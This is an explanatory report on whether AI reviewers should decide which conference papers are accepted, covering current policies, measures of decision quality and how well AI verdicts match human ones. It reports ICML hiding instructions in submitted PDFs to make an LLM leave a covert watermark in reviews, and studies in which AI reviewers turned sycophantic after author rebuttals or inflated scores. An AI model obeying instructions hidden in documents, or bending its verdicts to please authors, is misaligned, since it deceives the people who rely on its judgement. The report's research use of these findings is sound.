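# Whether AI reviewers should decide which conference papers are accepted

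## How conferences accept papers and what AI may do in the process today

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication. At a large artificial intelligence conference, volunteers review each submitted paper, a more senior researcher weighs their reviews, and the organisers issue an acceptance decision, which is the final verdict to accept or reject the paper. Since 2025, conferences have begun to add AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is a system that reads a paper and writes a review, with or without a score. It is built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such systems can now review every paper at a major conference within a day. Conferences have so far used them to advise people. Whether AI reviewers should make acceptance decisions themselves depends on how often their decisions would be right and how often human decisions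 are.

The decision to accept or reject a conference paper carries unusual weight in computer science. In most fields, researchers present work at conferences but are judged on the journal articles that follow. Computer science conferences publish the work themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a terminal venue and notes that many review full papers rather than just abstracts, and that researchers often rate them as highly as journals or higher. An acceptance helps a machine learning PhD student's career roughly as much as a paper in a leading journal helps a biologist's.

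### Growth in submissions

AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), received more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from about 15,000 the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, add that the organisers had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as for AAAI-25. Published submission counts differ, probably because they were taken at different stages of the process. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors. The program chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, report more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 papers, each paper with at least two human reviews. In the main track, 22,977 papers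 reached full review.

According to Kim and colleagues, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and accepted 6,552 (26.6%) of the 2026 submissions. Its 2026 committee had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, or about one area chair for every fourteen papers. Some of the reviewers were authors who were required to serve, and AAAI-27 also requires qualified authors to be available to review. A committee that grows this fast has to take in less experienced people, so human decisions in 2026 may not be as good as they were ten years ago.

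### One paper's way through AAAI-27

AAAI-27 takes place in Montréal in February 2027. AAAI's call for papers, *Main Technical Track*, sets out a two-phase process. Authors had to register an abstract by July 21, 2026 and upload the paper by July 28, with seven pages of content and no names, because authors and reviewers may not know each other's identities. At this stage, the organisers can desk-reject a paper that breaks the rules, which means rejecting it without full review.

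In Phase 1, two members of the program committee each read the paper, write a review and rate it. (A shorter outline from AAAI (2026) lists three reviewers at this stage.) The paper also gets an AI-generated review, which has no rating or recommendation and which the human reviewers can see only after submitting their own. A senior program committee member, working under an area chair and the program chairs, then decides whether the paper goes forward. If the reviews are negative enough, the paper is rejected at this stage. Rejection notices were scheduled for September 24, eight weeks after the deadline, and rejected authors have no chance to answer the reviews.

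Papers that survive get more human reviewers, for up to five reviews in total. The new reviewers cannot see the earlier reviews until they have written their own, which keeps their opinions independent. In late October, the authors read all the reviews, including the AI review, and write a response to correct mistakes and answer questions. The reviewers then discuss the paper. The senior committee member receives an AI-generated summary of the discussion, showing where the human reviewers agree and disagree, and recommends a decision. Final decisions were due on November 30.

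At most machine learning conferences, an area chair (AC) does the senior member's job. The AC weighs the reviews of a set of papers, recommends accepting or rejecting each one, and writes a meta-review that summarises the reviews and explains the recommendation. AAAI splits this work between two layers. At ICML, senior area chairs discuss the borderline papers and help the program chairs, who make the final decisions. ICML 2026 had four program chairs and about 6,000 papers for each of them, so in practice the recommendations they receive must settle most cases.

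An area chair (AC) does more than average the scores. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, tells its ACs to read the reviewers' comments closely and not to focus too much on the scores. An AC there may overrule reviewers who all agree, if the AC's justification is as thorough as a full review.

### Six roles for AI, in order of power

AI could enter this process at several points. From least power to most, the roles are:

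1. Private feedback to authors: the AI comments on a draft, and only the authors read the comments.
2. Advisory review: the AI's review goes to reviewers or chairs, who may use it or ignore it.
3. Score: the AI also rates the paper, and its rating sits beside the human ones.
4. Early rejection of weak papers: the AI turns down papers at the bottom, and people review the rest.
5. Verdict on clear cases: the AI accepts strong papers and rejects weak ones, and people decide those in between.
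6. Verdict on all papers: people step in only on appeal or when something has gone wrong.

Private feedback, advisory review and scores are advisory uses of AI, in which people may consult the output but still make the decision. At early rejection and every level above it, the AI has decision authority, meaning that its decision on a paper stands unless someone intervenes.

An AI score can work as an early rejection even if it is officially only a score. Suppose a conference gives its area chairs AI scores and tells them to spend no time on papers that score below 3. Those papers will be rejected unless somebody goes looking for them. Scores are riskier than written reviews because anyone can sort 20,000 papers by score, whereas someone has to read a review to use it.

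The errors an AI can make also change as it gains authority. An AI that can only reject early will produce some false rejects, papers that met the venue's standard but were turned down. It can't let a bad paper in, since people review whatever it passes. Once it also decides the clear cases, it can produce false accepts, papers that get in without meeting the standard. Starting with early rejection is cautious in that it rules out false accepts by the AI, but at AAAI it would give the AI the decisions that are hardest to correct, because authors have no right of reply in Phase 1.

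### The rules in force

Private AI feedback for authors is already common. For the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), authors had a week in September to run a draft through Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses Gemini models (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Each eligible author got one voucher, and each paper could go through once. Reviewers, area chairs and program chairs never see the feedback. Earlier versions ran at STOC (a theoretical computer science conference), ICML and NeurIPS. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results reported that the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google staff co-wrote the post that reports this result, and it covers only authors who chose to answer, but the figure suggests that AI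 can change a paper substantially without deciding whether it is accepted.

AAAI is at the next level, where AI reviews are advisory. When it announced its first pilot, AAAI (2025) ruled out automated accept or reject decisions and numerical ratings from the AI. It has kept both limits for 2027, when humans alone will again decide. Cost is not the obstacle, since the AAAI-26 system reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers in under 24 hours for less than a dollar each. If anything, the rules have become slightly stricter. For AAAI-26, senior committee members weighed the AI review along with the human ones when choosing which papers to promote to Phase 2. For AAAI-27, the AI review will be visible to the people involved but have no other formal role.

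ICML's rules cover how human reviewers may use LLMs. ICML 2025 banned reviewers from using them. For 2026, ICML introduced two parallel policies because some researchers saw LLMs as a chance to improve peer review and others saw them as a grave danger (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The conservative policy bans LLMs entirely. The permissive policy lets reviewers ask an LLM to explain concepts, find related work and polish the final text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Even the permissive policy allows less than advisory review, since the LLM may help a reviewer understand the paper but may not judge it.

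NeurIPS 2026 allowed more AI use, but only in an experiment. The conference planned to randomly assign participating reviewers, paper by paper, to one of three conditions: no AI, open-ended conversation with an LLM on the reviewing site, or conversation with more structured guidance. Reviewers and authors had to consent. Area chairs would rate the resulting reviews without knowing the condition. Outside the experiment, main-track reviewers may not use LLMs, and NeurIPS bans them altogether in its separate track for evaluations and datasets. CHI 2027, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, is also piloting AI-assisted tools. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress that humans remain responsible.

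The closest thing to early rejection by AI has come from software that detects AI writing. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, after running them through a detector made by the company Pangram. For another 123, it asked for evidence of substantial human engagement. The case is borderline because the detector's classifications largely determined which papers were rejected, but the organisers made the decision, after analyses of the detector's reliability, and they rejected papers for breaching the track's AI policy, not for the quality of the research.

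None of these conferences lets an AI reviewer accept or reject a paper. Agents4Science, a 2025 experiment in which AI systems served as both authors and reviewers, came closer. Two developments at journals in November 2026 did not change what AI reviewers may decide. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) kept a medical journal family's ban on reviewers using AI, partly to protect the confidentiality of manuscripts.

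The other is a proposal by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, that some journals could skip routine human reviews. An editor would decide from the paper, an AI review and the author's response to it. The AI would replace the human reviewers but stay on the advisory rung, because the ladder measures authority and the editor would still make the decision. It is less clear how freely an editor could disagree with the only review available.

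### AI judgement that arrives anyway

Human reviewers also use AI on their own initiative, sometimes against the rules. ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders can look for signs of this. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a Pangram detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR's rules at the time allowed AI help with spelling and grammar, but having an LLM write the entire review was a potential breach of its code of ethics.

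Pangram sells the detector, so it matters how the detector was tested. Emi also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed no fully human review as fully AI-generated. But that test included no human-written reviews that an LLM had polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had LLMs polish the grammar and flow of human reviews from 2017 or earlier, then ran five detectors on the results. Pangram's detector classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI. The researchers argue that the 21% probably includes some reviews with only partial AI involvement.

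Even if all the other ICLR reviewers had polished their reviews with an LLM, a 3.1% error rate would only lower the 21% figure to about 18.5%. Reviewers who jot down a few points and have an LLM expand them into prose are a bigger source of uncertainty. Their judgement is at least partly human, but the LLM wrote the text, which is all a detector analyzes.

Acceptance decisions depend on the judgement in a review. Emi found that reviews with more AI-generated text tend to give higher scores. He takes this as a sign that reviewers let the AI judge the paper, since rewording alone should not change scores. This is uncertain, because reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient to begin with. If he is even partly right, AI is in effect scoring papers through these reviews. The scores are submitted under a person's name, and the area chair counts them as human. That gives AI more power than it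 has in AAAI's official AI review, which is labelled and has no score.

Bans have not stopped reviewers from using LLMs. Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after ICML 2026 and received 1,486 responses. Among respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. ICML had also hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs that told an LLM to leave a covert watermark in any review it wrote. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that this led to the desk rejection of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules they agreed to.

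Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of the two policies and found almost no difference in outcomes. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. The trial does not show whether AI use changed decisions, or how many, because both policies forbid AI judgement and many reviewers broke each one.

ICLR now relies more on disclosure. In its response to AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026, ICLR (2025) used detectors only to triage suspect reviews and asked area chairs to help with the rest. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and the exchange with the LLM. A substantial mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation. The policy is right to focus on whose judgement the review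 contains, but it depends on reviewers admitting that they used an LLM, and the ICML survey suggests that a fair number would not.

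## What makes an acceptance decision right

A claim that an AI reviewer is 80% accurate means little without the standard it was measured against, because conference papers have no established correct decisions. Researchers usually compare AI reviewers with human scores or decisions because these are easy to collect. There are at least four other possible standards: the decision a second committee would make, the judgment of a careful expert panel, later citations or use, and errors discovered later. Each of these standards is misleading for some papers, and an AI can do well by one and badly by another.

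### Correctness and the limit on places

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists three main functions of a review: verification (are the claims supported?), gatekeeping (is the paper good enough for this venue?) and improvement (what should the authors change?). An acceptance decision depends on the first two, which require different kinds of evidence.

Verification tests whether a result is correct, and the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what reviewers think of it. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem stated in the paper. Many machine learning papers also rest on experiments, which a proof checker can't check.

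Another way to get a clear right answer is to plant an error in a paper. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to map how the claims and evidence in each of 257 published papers depend on each other. It then replaced passages with contradictions, some in a main claim and some in minor details, to produce 1,164 altered papers. A reviewer either finds the contradiction or misses it, so no human score is needed. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When people read 50 of the replaced passages, they judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

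Acceptance decisions also depend on judgments of novelty and significance, which reviewers make under a limit on the number of places. The main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, according to *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (NeurIPS, 2025), the slides from a session at the conference. If there had been room for another thousand papers, some of the rejected papers would have been accepted unchanged. Meeting the venue's standard therefore partly means being better than that year's competition. Lawrence (2015), in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, adds that there is no natural gap in quality between good and bad papers, and that the cutoff often falls at the level of quality where papers are most concentrated.

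The limit on places also ties false accepts to false rejects. Suppose 1,000 papers compete for 250 places and exactly 250 of them deserve one. If the committee accepts 100 papers that don't deserve a place, it must reject 100 that do. The 100 false accepts make up 40% of the accepted papers, but the 100 false rejects make up only 13% of the rejected ones. Whether a paper is correct doesn't depend on the number of places, so a paper whose main theorem is false should be rejected even if the conference has places to spare.

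### The decision people made

The conference's recorded decision is the easiest standard to use, and for most papers it is a reasonable first guess at the right decision. It misleads when the decision had nothing to do with the paper's merit. For example, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 desk-rejected 497 papers because of their authors' conduct as reviewers. An AI reviewer that recommended accepting a strong paper from that group would be counted as wrong under this standard.

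Such papers are few, and a careful researcher can remove them from the data. A deeper problem is that this standard treats the human committee's decisions as right by definition. If the committee rejected a good paper and the AI would have accepted it, the test counts the AI's decision as an error. The test can therefore measure how well an AI imitates people, but not whether it decides better than they do.

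### The decision a second committee would make

A conference can test how reliable its acceptance decisions are by having two independent committees decide on the same papers. NeurIPS has run two of these consistency experiments.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, ran the original experiment. They divided the program committee in two and had both halves review the same 170 papers, picked at random from the 1,678 submissions. They assigned reviewers to a half at random and area chairs by hand, so that each half covered all the subjects. Area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but reviewers did not. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that four papers dropped out and that, of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

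The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%, but of the 43 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 22. Other reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers the conference accepted.

Both figures are correct, but the 74% agreement rate is misleading. One committee accepted 43 of the 166 papers and rejected 123. Someone who rejected all 166 without reading them would have agreed with that committee 123 times, exactly as often as the other committee did. When about three quarters of papers are rejected, raw agreement mostly measures how often both committees reject the same paper.

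Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two committees would reach by chance if each kept its own acceptance rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 2014 the two committees accepted 25.9% and 26.5% of the papers and agreed on 74.1% of decisions. At those acceptance rates, they would have agreed on 61.3% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (74.1 − 61.3) / (100 − 61.3), or about 0.33. Rejecting every paper would give a kappa of exactly 0.

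NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers, and this time the committees did not know which papers were duplicates. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the same pattern in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
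| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 | 203 |
| Raw agreement | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Agreement from rejecting everything | 73.5% or 74.1% | 76.6% or 77.9% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

(Rejecting everything has two figures because the two committees in each year had slightly different acceptance rates.)

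The 2021 figures slightly overstate how much the committees agreed. The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which removed both copies at once. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa falls to about 0.31. However, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy looked more likely to be accepted, which may have made the two decisions differ more often.

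Growth does not seem to have made decisions more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021, though the comparison is loose because the 2014 experiment was small. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) puts the 95% confidence interval for the share of split decisions at 19.2% to 32.6% in 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% in 2021. Huang also used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and found split decisions on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method somewhat overstated how consistent committees were when checked against the 2021 experiment, so the true rate at ICLR may be higher.

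This noise limits how well any system can predict a single committee's decisions. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) give each paper its own probability p of acceptance, so two independent committees disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). They choose a spread of probabilities that gives an average acceptance rate of 26% and an average disagreement rate of 23%. An ideal predictor, given p for every paper, would predict acceptance whenever p was above one half and be right about 83.3% of the time. Predicting rejection for every paper, which requires no knowledge of the papers, would be right 74% of the time, only about nine percentage points less.

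The ceiling is a rough estimate based on one experiment, but it explains why Konan and colleagues test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Rejecting every paper in such a test scores only 50%, while the estimated ceiling is still 80.2%, which makes it much easier to distinguish a good system from a useless one.

A second committee is a better standard than a single recorded decision, because it shows how often a competent group of people would have decided differently. But agreement between two committees doesn't guarantee that their decisions are good. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. These committees would agree perfectly but make worthless decisions.

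### The judgment of an expert panel

A panel of specialists with plenty of time should make fewer careless mistakes than a volunteer with five papers and a deadline. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assembled a similar panel for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, although it judged reviews and did not make acceptance decisions. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently.

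The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 59.9% of the time on its significance, which they rated on three levels. This fits the idea that correctness is easier to settle than importance. But kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was similar for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. The scientists rated most criticisms correct, so any two of them would usually agree on correctness by chance. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided ratings better and was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. AC1 is probably the fairer summary here, but the low kappa suggests that experts agree much less about which criticisms are wrong than the 85.8% figure implies.

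A panel can also mislead by judging a paper's quality but not its interest to the wider conference. Three specialists in a narrow subfield may all rightly admire a careful paper that few other people at the conference would want to read, and the conference may still be right to accept a different paper instead.

Presentation can also influence experts' judgments. In the session at NeurIPS 2025, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described an experiment in which researchers lengthened reviews without adding any useful information. Evaluators gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. Polish could similarly sway a panel that judges papers. Panels also take time. The scientists in the *Nature* study spent nearly six hours per paper, so a conference could use a panel for a sample of papers but not for all of them.

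### Later citations and use

Citations come from the whole field, after the excitement of the deadline has passed. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence used citations to follow up on its papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found essentially no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

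Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. The data support a weaker conclusion. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when all the scores in a sample are high. The correlation of 0.22 is also weak, and it leaves out the nearly 600 rejected papers they could not find. It does seem clear that scores did not predict which accepted papers would succeed. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also earns citations.

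ICLR's review scores were also a poor guide to a different kind of influence, disruptiveness, which is roughly how far a paper turned later research in a new direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected papers and found no distinguishable difference in their average disruptiveness. Of the rejected papers, 10.3% made the top tenth, against 9.5% of the accepted ones. Either the committees could not recognise disruptive work or they were selecting for something else, such as rigour.

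Citation counts can overstate or understate a paper's merit. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues point out in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) that surveys, datasets and tools attract many citations, while a paper that settles a question attracts none. Accepting such a paper could then look like a mistake. Citations also depend on the acceptance decision itself, because a place at a leading conference gives a paper more readers.

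A conference that only wanted to select highly cited papers would do better to wait for early citations than to review submissions. Church and colleagues found that, for 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019. Appearing at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had a correlation of only 0.07 with citations in 2019. But authors need a decision before early citations exist, so neither human nor AI reviewers can use them.

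How well an AI reviewer does can depend on the standard used to judge it. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found that LLM scores correlated only weakly with human scores, at about 0.15, but more strongly with later citations. This would disappoint an organiser who wants an AI to imitate reviewers, but might encourage one who wants to find influential papers. The citation result should be read with caution, though. Citations take years to build up, so the models may have read about the successful papers during training.

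### Errors that turn up later

If somebody finds a fatal error in a paper after publication, the decision to accept it was probably wrong. Such errors are therefore a good way to identify some false accepts, but a researcher has to decide which errors count.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5 checker that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They ran it on 2,500 published machine learning papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. If any error made an acceptance wrong, nearly every acceptance would be wrong. Most of the mistakes were minor, but in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers the checker flagged a potentially substantive one, which could change a result or mislead a reader.

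These counts are estimates. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). When the researchers planted 90 errors in five of their own papers, the checker caught 60% on average.

A paper can contain a substantive error and still be rightly accepted. One ICLR paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The checker and the human expert both classified the error as substantive because it could mislead readers, but most people would correct the number rather than withdraw the paper.

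This standard is also one-sided, because an AI that rejected every paper would never let an error through. Bianchi and colleagues checked published papers, as most people who look for errors do. That can reveal false accepts but not good papers that a committee turned away.

### Noise, bias and differences of taste

The consistency experiments measure noise, the variation in decisions that depends on who happens to review the paper. They can't detect a bias that both committees share. The organisers' slides from the NeurIPS 2025 session list several possible biases that hiding the authors' names does not remove, including biases about resubmitted papers, decorative mathematics and positive results. If both committees rejected a good paper because it was a resubmission, the experiment would count the decision as consistent.

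Adding reviewers reduces noise because their individual quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Authors can submit a paper that was rejected by bad luck to another conference and may get a different result, but resubmitting is less likely to help if the rejection came from a bias that reviewers elsewhere share. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference is going to make errors, some variation may be good because it prevents the same type of paper from being rejected every time. This matters for AI reviewers, which may make the same mistakes on the same papers.

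Noise in reviewing is a mixture of taste and error. Cortes and Lawrence analyzed the 2014 review scores and found that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Some of those opinions may have been mistakes, but others may have come from legitimate differences over, say, whether an original idea makes up for thin experiments.

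In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. The chairs gave feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some splits were disputes about how valuable the work was. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work.

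Clear fatal errors seem to account for little of the disagreement between the two committees. When the committees disagreed on a paper, the conference accepted it unless one of them had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected only four papers for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. But these counts include only flaws that somebody noticed. Errors that both committees missed don't show up as disagreement, and mistakes later found in published papers suggest that there are many such errors.

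### Whether AI need only match people

One argument from the consistency experiments is that human decisions are close to chance, so an AI that matches them is good enough, and it is faster and cheaper. The closest published argument is in *APRES* (2026), which calls consistency a fundamental prerequisite for fair review and finds that committees of LLMs disagree with each other less often than the NeurIPS committees did.

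Human committees agree on which papers to accept more often than they would by chance, so the machine learning researcher Ben Recht exaggerates when he describes ICML's accepted papers as "a random subset" of the submissions in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). In 2021, the real committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, while committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. For 2014, Lawrence estimates that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first one accepted, while a random committee would have accepted 25% of them.

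In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. Individual reviewers also disagree more than whole committees may appear to. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimates from reviews of 26,731 submissions that two human reviewers would rank a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 61.0% figure is probably somewhat low because the reviews being compared often came from different people for each paper.

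It is also unclear what matching people would mean. If it means agreeing with a committee as often as a second committee does, a system that rejects every paper would qualify. *ReviewerToo* (2025) instead compares an AI reviewer with the average human reviewer. The AI reproduced ICLR decisions with 81.8% accuracy and the human reviewer with 83.9%. But the human reviewers had helped make those decisions, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A fair comparison would put the AI against people who had no part in the decision, and would correct for the share of papers rejected.

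An AI could pass that test, agreeing with a committee as well as a second committee does, and still make worse decisions. In about half of their responses in 2021, chairs attributed the split to a borderline paper, and either decision on such a paper is defensible. An AI could disagree with a committee just as often because it accepts papers with broken proofs, or because it rejects unusual work from every author who submits it. Agreement rates count all of these disagreements equally. Greater consistency wouldn't settle the matter either, since the imaginary committees who count references are also consistent.

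An AI does not have to be perfect to make acceptance decisions, since human reviewers aren't perfect either. Two good committees would often disagree about a borderline paper, so it is hard to say that an AI's choice there is wrong. But matching the human error rate would be a poor target for papers with a false central claim, because correctness is the part of the decision where someone can sometimes show that the reviewers were mistaken.

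Even an AI that decided as well as today's committees would solve only one of peer review's problems. It would relieve thousands of reviewers, but the conference would still accept as many invalid papers as it does now. Recht reports a talk in which Mel Andrews argued that advocates of AI review confuse institutional concerns, such as the burden of unpaid reviewing, with epistemic ones, such as the failure to weed out invalid papers.

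## How often AI verdicts match human decisions

Reported agreement between AI verdicts and human decisions ranges from no better than guessing to about as good as a human reviewer's. Much of the spread comes from differences in which papers researchers chose, what the AI got to read, and how well a trivial strategy would have done on the same papers.

### Verdicts to accept or reject

*ReviewerToo* tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025. The model reviewed each paper under several personas, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour and an empiricist who looks for sound experiments. On their own, the better personas matched the conference's decision on about 70% of the papers (71.9% for the theorist, 67.6% for the empiricist). The 81.8% mentioned earlier came from a larger system, in which another AI agent read all the personas' reviews,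 checked their claims and wrote a meta-review.

ICLR had accepted 893 of these papers, so rejecting every paper would have matched 54.5% of its decisions. A classifier based only on word frequencies matched 63.7%. The single personas, at around 70%, beat that classifier by only about four to eight percentage points.

The sample also contains many easy cases. It includes every paper that ICLR chose for an oral or spotlight, the top two tiers, but only 300 of the 3,115 posters, the ordinary accepted papers. The top tiers make up two thirds of accepted papers in the sample but only 16% at the conference. The sample also includes 500 papers that their authors withdrew, in many cases probably after poor reviews. These easy cases may be why the full system scored slightly above 80%, the rough ceiling that Konan and colleagues estimated for a perfect predictor on a balanced sample. The same system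 would probably do worse at a real conference, where far more papers are near the cutoff.

Changing the persona in the prompt made the model nearly useless. With a "critical" persona, it matched 53.6% of human decisions, about the same as rejecting every paper, and with a "permissive" one it matched 46.8%, about the same as accepting every paper.

Author responses also made the verdicts worse. In one version of the test, an AI agent playing the author answered the reviews, and the AI reviewers could then revise their verdicts. The empiricist's F1 score, a measure that here gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, fell from 70.7 to 60.4, and the other leading personas also declined. These reviewers now accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected. The researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever they are told. If they are right, an AI that decided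 after the author response would reward authors for arguing back, even when their arguments were weak.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tested an AI as an area chair instead. They drew 300 papers at random from ICLR 2025, gave GPT-4o all the human reviews of each paper, and asked it for a meta-review with a decision. Authors had withdrawn 70 of the papers, which left 230 with a real decision. The AI matched that decision for 167 of them, or 72.6%, compared with the 53.5% it would have matched by rejecting every paper.

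People accepted 107 of the 230 papers. The AI accepted 44 of those 107 and none of the papers that people rejected. The two disagreed only on the remaining 63 papers, 59% of those the conference accepted, which the AI would have turned down.

Cohen's kappa for these decisions works out to about 0.43, higher than the roughly 0.33 between two NeurIPS committees. But the AI had an easier task than a second committee, because it read the same reviews and scores as the area chair whose decision it was trying to match. The experiment is therefore evidence about AI as an area chair working from human reviews, but not about whether an AI could decide from the paper alone.

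The same model erred the other way when Sharma and colleagues had it review ICLR 2025 papers itself. Almost all of GPT-4o's scores were 6 or 7 on a ten-point scale, and it scored weak papers far higher than human reviewers did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

About half of the real meta-reviews in the sample showed signs of LLM help. GPT-4o's verdict matched the area chair's in 68.9% of those cases, compared with 76.9% of the others. If the area chairs who used an LLM had simply copied its verdict, GPT-4o would probably have matched them more often than the rest.

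### Ranking papers

An AI that rejects too many papers may still rank them correctly, in which case a conference could fix the problem by moving the cutoff. Low accuracy can result from either a bad ranking or a bad cutoff, so many researchers report the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

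Baumann and colleagues computed the AUC for ICLR 2026, using submitted reviews that Pangram's detector classified as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with at least one AI and one human review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. Both figures are precise to about 0.01.

Part of this gap arises because papers typically had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, of which a fifth were AI-generated, so a typical paper in this group had one AI review and three human ones. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047 (0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores).

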